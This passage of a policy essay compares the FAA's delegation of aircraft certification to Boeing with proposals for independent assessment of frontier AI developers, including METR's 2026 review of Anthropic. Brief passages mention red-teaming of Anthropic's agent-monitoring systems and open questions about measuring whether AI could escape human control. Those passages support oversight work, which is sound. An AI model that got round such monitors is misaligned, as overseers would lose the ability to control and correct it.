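The 2018 law that expanded delegation required the FAA to "delegate fully" to each company in its ODA programme the functions listed in that company's manual, unless an inspection or investigation gave the agency reason to withhold any of them. If the FAA did withhold a function, it had to help the company regain full authority. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 removed both duties, according to notes in the U.S. Code.

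The new law also changed who controls the employees who act for the FAA. The provisions are in *Title 49—Transportation* of the U.S. Code, and the table shows the results of applying the test to them.

| Question | Before the 2020 Act | For representatives chosen since January 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects them? | Boeing | Boeing proposes them; the FAA approves or rejects them |
| Who pays them? | Boeing | Boeing |
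| Who can dismiss them? | Boeing; the FAA could withdraw delegated authority | Boeing can end the job; the FAA can withdraw its approval of a person at any time |
| Who sees the raw data? | Boeing; the FAA saw what it requested or received | The same, but Boeing must disclose safety-critical information |
| Who can refuse a type certificate? | The FAA | The FAA |

The disclosure duty is the change most relevant to MCAS. Makers must tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command, including how it might fail. The Act also requires the FAA to check assumptions about pilots before it delegates approval of any feature whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, except for routine tasks.

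Together, these rules would have made it much harder for Boeing to present MCAS as a small addition to speed trim. But the rule on pilots depends on the hazard rating, so a rating of "major", like the one Boeing gave MCAS, could exempt a feature unless someone at the FAA questioned the rating.

The Act bans supervisors from interfering with representatives and lets the FAA personally fine supervisors who do. The U.S. Code defines interference as "blatant or egregious" behaviour meant to influence a representative, such as threats. It also counts other duties that conflict with certification work. A manager who quietly gave a difficult representative a smaller pay rise would be hard to catch under that definition. Representatives must report interference to an office within the company, which investigates and then sends its findings to the FAA.

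The Act also requires the FAA to independently review the pilot training a manufacturer proposes, and it restricts what the manufacturer may promise buyers before the agency has decided. Congress had in mind promises like the one Boeing made to Southwest about simulator training for the 737 MAX.

### How much of the Act took effect

Billy Nolen, then acting head of the FAA, told senators that the agency had met more than 60 percent of the Act's requirements, according to AVweb's *Senate Committee Interviews Nolen On FAA Safety, Certification Reform*. Senators complained that progress was slow, particularly on a review of the FAA's workforce. The percentage is hard to interpret because a report to Congress can count as much as a rule that every manufacturer must follow.

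One of the Act's most important requirements was that aircraft makers have a safety management system, a formal process for finding hazards and reducing them before they cause an accident. The FAA published the final rule in April 2024 and gave existing manufacturers until May 2027 to comply, more than six years after Congress passed the Act. Boeing had promised the FAA such a system in a 2015 settlement.

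Congress itself loosened another requirement. After December 2022, the Act would have stopped the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern system for ranking cockpit warnings. Boeing was late with two new versions of the 737 MAX that lacked such a system, so Congress exempted them that month. In return, it required other safety improvements across the 737 MAX fleet, including a better way of checking the angle of attack.

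According to FAA testimony, Congress extended several other provisions and added yearly training for Boeing's representatives and their counterparts elsewhere.

### What the expert panel found

The Act also ordered an outside review of companies that design and build airliners under delegated authority, which in practice meant Boeing. An expert panel held more than 250 interviews, examined seven surveys and over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, and published its findings in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*.

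In 2021, Boeing had moved the management of its representatives away from its design engineers. The panel thought this had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but not enough. Boeing could still punish a representative through pay or the ranking it used to decide whom to furlough. Some engineers had little contact with their new supervisors and in practice still reported to the old ones. A supervisor with power over a representative's pay and career could also take part in the yearly review of that person's certification work.

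Employees distrusted the company's reporting system, Speak Up, because they doubted its anonymity. Many preferred to report safety problems to their managers, but the panel could not verify that anyone tracked those reports afterward. Managers could also be assigned to investigate complaints from within their own chain of command.

The panel's most troubling finding about the FAA came from the agency's staff. They described cases in which FAA managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both a Boeing representative and the FAA's oversight team, without consulting either. The FAA had the power to refuse approval, but the people closest to the evidence could not rely on its managers to use that power.

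Boeing could not show whether its reforms were working, and it supplied no measurements of their effect on the certification unit when the panel asked. Product safety accounted for about 4 percent of the annual executive bonus for 2022 (5 points out of the 116 awarded). The bonus matters more than the wording of the company's safety policy, which Boeing changed in August 2023 from "we make safety our top priority" to "safety is our foundation", although the 2020 Act calls for codes of ethics that make safety the highest priority.

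These findings come mostly from interviews, so they cannot show how often retaliation occurred. But three years after Congress had tried to stop retaliation, the panel found several ways it could still happen. The FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations, of which 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

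### The door plug, and who had certified the aircraft

On January 5, 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, a door plug covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX about six minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. A flight attendant and seven passengers suffered minor injuries. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug the previous September to repair rivets and closed it without the four bolts that should have held it in place. Inspectors did not check the work because nobody had recorded it.

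The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the mid-exit door plug blowout on Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its workers (*Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*, 2025). The board also found that the FAA had failed to make Boeing correct repeated faults in how it documented the removal of parts. Boeing already had a voluntary safety management system, but the board called it inadequate and noted that it had no formal FAA oversight.

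The FAA, not Boeing, had issued the airworthiness certificate for this aircraft, which had four bolts missing. The agency had kept that job for every 737 MAX since November 2019. Its inspector wasn't necessarily careless, because the cabin wall hid the place where the bolts belonged and the records gave no reason to look behind it. An FAA inspector is much more independent than a Boeing employee, but that independence made no difference here, which shows the limits of taking back the last check in a long process.

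The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) explains why the agency's earlier checks were also weak. The FAA carried out more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers in three years, though its rules required only 54. But final assembly of the 737 and 787 involves more than 6,800 processes, and inspectors largely chose what to examine based on their own experience. They rarely visited outside the weekday first shift. Boeing had data on which areas and shifts at the 787 factory redid work most often, but FAA inspectors did not ask for it when they assessed the factory's risks.

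The audit also found that FAA managers had asked to expand the Boeing unit's functions without knowing about ongoing investigations into undue pressure on its members. The FAA had not enforced its requirement that Boeing report such allegations in enough detail.

The FAA responded to the blowout by limiting 737 MAX production to 38 aircraft a month and demanding a plan from Boeing. The agency later said it had "fundamentally changed" its oversight (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Changing how the factory worked was harder. In a Boeing survey in May 2024, only 47 percent of respondents agreed that schedule pressure did not cause their team to lower its standards (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2024). Some of the other 53 percent may have been neutral, but the result is poor for a company that had just had an accident like this.

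### The return of the certificates

From September 29, 2025, the FAA let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for 737 MAX and 787 aircraft every other week, while its own inspectors issued them in the weeks between. The FAA (2025) said this would free inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly. On July 20, 2026, the FAA let Boeing issue all of the certificates again, saying that over eight months it had seen "comparable production quality findings" whichever side issued them.

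This comparison is better evidence than eight months without an accident. Both groups of aircraft had the same designs and came from the same factories, so a large difference in the findings would probably have come from who checked the aircraft. No AI developer has offered a similar comparison to show that its own judgement of a model matches an outsider's.

The FAA's announcement gives no figures for the comparison and does not define "comparable", which leaves the agency as much latitude as "acceptable" leaves Google. The inspector general complained in 2024 that the FAA had no criteria for returning the authority, and neither announcement includes any. Boeing also knew which weeks were its own and had reason to be more careful in them. Similar findings could also mean that Boeing and the FAA missed the same faults, as the FAA did with the door plug.

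Eight months is also too short to reveal rare defects. If Boeing built 737 MAX aircraft at a rate of 42 a month, the limit for much of that period, and certified half of them, it would have certified 168. If one in every 1,000 aircraft had a defect as serious as the missing bolts, the chance that any of the 168 had one would be about 15 percent (1 − 0.999^168 ≈ 0.15). The comparison was suited to detecting common faults, such as badly fitted parts or incomplete paperwork.

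Critics have reason to question the timing of the FAA's decision to return certification authority to Boeing. The Trump administration had made the company a focus of its plans to revive American manufacturing, and some critics doubted that Boeing had really changed, according to KUOW. The FAA supported an increase in production to 47 aircraft a month in May 2026. Its head, Bryan Bedford, said the agency wanted to be "more collaborative" without softening its requirements (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*). But the FAA had not stopped enforcing its rules. It was seeking $3.1 million in fines from Boeing in the month it began returning the authority.

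The return looks more like a justified step than an erosion of the reforms. The FAA tried it on a limited scale first, can reverse it, and has a sensible use for the inspectors it frees. An inspector who watches workers close a door plug is more likely to notice missing bolts than one who signs a certificate after the wall is in place. The case would be much stronger if the agency published its findings and showed that the inspectors had moved to earlier stages of production.

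The failure behind the 737 MAX crashes was in the approval of the design, not in the issuing of these certificates. MCAS was part of the approved design, so an FAA inspector could have checked every 737 MAX before delivery and found nothing wrong with the software. Neither taking back the certificates in 2019 nor returning them in 2026 affected that weakness.

Boeing's representatives still approve parts of the company's designs, and in 2025 the FAA renewed the unit's authorization for three years. The 2020 Act restored some independence to this process, mainly over who becomes a representative and what the FAA must be told, but Boeing still pays the people who judge its work. The 737 MAX 7 and MAX 10, which Congress exempted from the cockpit warning rule, are a better test of the reform. In July 2026 Bedford expected to certify the MAX 7 that summer and the MAX 10 by the end of the year.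 Records of what the FAA asked about Boeing's assumptions in those designs, and whether it ever rejected an answer, would be much better evidence of independence than who signs the certificate for each finished aircraft.

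## Would outside assessors avoid the same conflict of interest?

AI developers can mostly choose and dismiss the outsiders who see their confidential records, because those outsiders usually come by invitation. Boeing has no such control over the FAA engineers who question its assumptions about the MAX 7. Several authors want to change this arrangement for AI, but they disagree about who should choose the assessor, who should pay, and whether the assessor should be able to stop a release.

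### Auditors and private regulators that developers hire

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors check developers' safety claims against confidential information, much as accountants check a company's books. The auditors would examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. They could read training and governance records and interview staff. An auditor with such access to Boeing might well have heard about the ten-second simulator result, since at least four of the company's authorized representatives knew about it.

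The proposal has four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. Level 1 is the best of current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally. They want the leading developers to move soon to level 2, where auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's statements. At level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4, so a developer that wanted to deceive its auditors might succeed.

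Audit findings would also expire when the facts behind them changed. Under this rule, Boeing's failure analysis would have lapsed when its managers approved a stronger MCAS.

Outside auditors could still have a conflict of interest, mainly because the developer would normally pay them. Brundage and colleagues only call for urgent work on alternatives to this arrangement, though they do propose other safeguards. Companies would disclose financial ties and use standard contracts, to stop them shopping for a friendly auditor. People moving between developers and auditors would have to wait before starting the new job, and a supervisory body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. But the auditor would have no veto, so a company could release a model despite a bad audit. Some of these researchers also have a stake in the idea, because they work for organisations that might carry out the audits,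 including METR and Apollo Research.

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government licenses private regulators and every developer must buy oversight from one of them. The government sets the safety outcomes, and the regulators compete to find good ways of achieving them. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) describes a version in which a developer needs its auditor's approval before releasing a model. The developer could then no longer write its own standard or decide alone that it had met that standard.

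Legislators have taken up parts of this idea. In 2026, Connecticut enacted a pilot that lets the state approve up to five private verifiers, whose certificates would help a developer in court. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives that July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers who report to federal officials.

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, objects that developers would typically select and pay their verifiers under these schemes. A verifier that fails a model could lose the customer to one that would have passed it, so competition could lower standards as easily as raise them. Offshore operators already hire and pay the auditors of their safety systems.

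The government could revoke a lax verifier's licence, but only if it noticed the laxity. Thomas argues that officials could confirm a verifier's results only by running their own tests, which would duplicate the work they had handed over. The same inability to check technical work weakened MMS. An official who does not understand lockdown sleeves cannot judge a drilling plan, and would have as much trouble judging a private firm's opinion of it.

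### An assessor with money at stake

AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own money when they judge how dangerous a model is. The developer would presumably still choose its insurer and pay the premiums. But an insurer that ignored danger to win business would have to pay when an accident happened, whereas the MMS official who approved BP's deep plug had no money at stake. If the law required insurance before release, developers could not release a model that no insurer would cover.

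Insurers can cover only limited losses. According to Thomas, the whole pool of private nuclear insurers in the United States offers policies of only $500 million, less than the cover for a single commercial aircraft, and the government insures losses above that.

A low coverage limit gives the insurer less reason to prevent accidents. Suppose an AI accident would cost $50 billion and the insurer would pay the first $500 million. A safeguard that costs $5 million a year would lower the yearly chance of the accident by one in 1,000. It would save society $50 million a year on average but save the insurer only $500,000, so the insurer would have no financial reason to insist on it.

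Insurers also need data to set a price. Thomas points to cybersecurity, where companies keep the data to themselves and it soon goes out of date. Cyber insurers failed for decades to make their customers safer, and recently succeeded by requiring basic precautions such as prompt software updates. An insurer pricing an AI catastrophe with no record of earlier ones might produce a number as groundless as AECL's estimate of one in 100 billion.

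### Rules for the whole industry

Thomas prefers an industry body with legal powers. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Fees from the firms provide most of FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, but the firms can't switch to a more lenient regulator. Industry funding is much less dangerous when companies can't choose their assessor.

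For AI, Congress would create a supervising agency and make every frontier developer join the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group that includes every major developer except xAI. If a model scored above a set level on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to submit further test results before release. The forum could block or suspend the model and fine the company, and the agency would have the final say over rules and penalties. If the forum failed to act, the agency could go to court itself.

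This would relieve some of the competitive pressure that shaped the 737 MAX and that Anthropic cited when it dropped its promise to pause. No American developer could gain an advantage by testing less than the rules required. But the companies would help write those rules, as oil companies did for MMS, which halved the testing of blowout preventers because the industry said the devices were reliable. Thomas would counter the companies' influence with independent directors, public comment and an agency willing to intervene. He adds that a dozen AI companies would be easier to watch than thousands of brokers. However, a group that small would also find it easier to agree on a lenient rule.

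Barkett and colleagues want an AI counterpart to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents but does not regulate airlines or aircraft makers. This body would be able to get access without the developer's cooperation, receive its funding from other sources and publish its own assessments. It could have compared the Therac-25 reports from Hamilton and Yakima without waiting for AECL to connect them.

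Like the board, it could not stop a release. Barkett and colleagues would give that power to safety staff inside each developer and forbid managers under pressure to ship from overruling them. The developer could later abolish this arrangement unless a law required it.

| Proposal | Who selects the assessor | Who pays | What the assessor sees | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Developer, under standard terms | Usually the developer | Confidential records, model internals and staff | No |
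| Regulatory markets | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | Whatever the licensing rules require | Yes, if the law requires approval first |
| Compulsory insurance | Developer, among willing insurers | Developer | Whatever the insurer demands before offering cover | Only if no insurer will cover the model |
| Industry body | Congress, by making membership compulsory | All members, through fees | Results that its rules make developers submit | Yes, under the agency's supervision |
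| Public investigator | Government | Anyone except the developers | What it needs, without the developer's consent | No |

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is a good test of what an outsider can accomplish with wide access but no legal power. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, the subject of one of the company's capability thresholds.

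The outside assessors interviewed about fifteen employees. According to a METR passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they also saw figures on training and computing power, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. But they could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

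METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. The main published evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

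Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR said the lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but called that judgement very uncertain.

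### Two versions of one risk report

METR also reviewed the part of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report on automated research. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the point at which its threshold applies.

METR could also read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

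Anthropic's public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two. Boeing's description of MCAS as part of the speed trim system was also technically true. In both cases, the wording made a closer look seem less necessary. Only someone with the private version could have noticed the difference. METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had on July 15 was low.

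METR had already disagreed with the company in May, when METR (2026) found that the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the sample size and framing of a staff survey on which Anthropic had partly relied. It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists a revised threshold for automated research among the changes since February. METR's criticism may have contributed to that revision, though the order of events does not prove it.

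### What Anthropic removed

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Readers therefore get METR's conclusions without most of the reasons for them. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and say whether its findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

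According to Mowshowitz, the missing parts include the analysis of what might slow further acceleration. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the reasons for thinking AI was the main cause are also missing. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the unredacted text.

Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a plausible safety reason, because describing what makes research faster could help a careless competitor. It is an equally good commercial reason, and outsiders can't tell how much each consideration influenced the decision.

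Anthropic does not seem to redact out of habit. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but removed nothing. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. Anthropic held back most about the speed of its own research, a subject on which information is worth most to competitors and the public has few other sources.

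The terms may be improving. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team was getting access like an employee's. Under this arrangement, Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes, according to a Ukrainian news report by Dmytro Syzov (2026). It can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architectures, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. Anthropic had a much broader right to redact the November assessment, perhaps because METR had started work two months before the announcement. METR's next full assessment should show whether the narrower terms hold.

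### What METR could not compel

METR could not delay a model, correct the public version of the August report, or demand a document that Anthropic wanted to withhold. Five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold, but the company decided when and how to tell them.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, says METR is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, with two and a half people at Anthropic, when the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 employees and still could not keep up.

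The same essay objects to personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. METR has been willing to contradict Anthropic in public, which is evidence against the worst interpretation of these ties but doesn't show what a more distant assessor would have written.

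METR avoids the conflict that AI Frontiers worries about most, because it took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, so METR could probably annoy a developer without endangering its finances. But it did use free tokens, the units in which companies meter the use of their models, and it says that developers' tokens and access also support its research and engineering. Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate, and METR meets the financial part better than the operational part.

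METR depends more on access. If Anthropic withdrew it, METR could no longer do the work that makes its assessments valuable, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Boeing's representatives faced similar pressure because they risked their pay and careers by being difficult. A legal right of access would remove most of the pressure on METR. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should subpoena the full report, which could let officials see the evidence without giving it to competitors.

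### Expertise, secrecy and delay

Developers have reasons to resist giving outside assessors a larger role. Outsiders may not understand the technology, each extra person with access raises the risk of leaks, and an audit required before a release will delay it.

METR's record is fairly good evidence that outside assessors can have the necessary expertise. METR found the weaknesses in Anthropic's reports, and one of its employees spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI, with a colleague from Redwood Research, also revealed new ones. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected much acceleration at Anthropic. If so, the team had lacked information more than skill, and Anthropic's internal data supplied that information.

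A deeper problem is that nobody has the expertise to settle some of the questions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control. An auditor can check a company's accounts because accountants agree on what a profit is. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it. This uncertainty gives developers no special claim to be the judges, and it is a reason to publish more of the evidence so that other researchers can argue over it.

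The worry about secrecy has some basis. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models in March and ran up substantial charges. In May, attackers probed its servers and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had left exposed by accident. METR treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. It believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it reached that conclusion about its own systems, with help from consultants it works with, so readers have to trust METR much as they have to trust a developer.

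Assessors can limit the risk of leaks. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and restricts the most sensitive to small groups. Under the October arrangement, six METR researchers use laptops and offices that Anthropic provides, so much of the material need not leave the company's systems. Brundage and colleagues add that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, possible buyers and hired hackers under strict contracts. Anthropic's redactions affected what the public could read after METR had seen the evidence, so they are not a reason to deny assessors access.

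Delay is the strongest of the three objections. METR's assessment took eleven weeks. OpenAI launched models about every fifteen weeks during the period when Robinson wrote its safety reports, so an eleven-week review before each launch would have taken more than two-thirds of the time between launches. METR avoided this problem by working while Anthropic continued its own work. During the assessment, on September 22, METR also published a separate pre-release evaluation of another model, Claude Opus 5.5.

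Working alongside the company has a drawback too, because the verdict can come late. METR's verdict on the models of July 15 appeared on November 5, sixteen weeks later. If Anthropic was advancing at twice its old pace, it had by then made as much progress as it used to make in about 32 weeks. Brundage and colleagues would combine occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's management, with automatic monitoring and a new review after each major release or serious incident. That would shorten the wait for a verdict, but someone would still need the authority to hold a model back until it arrived.
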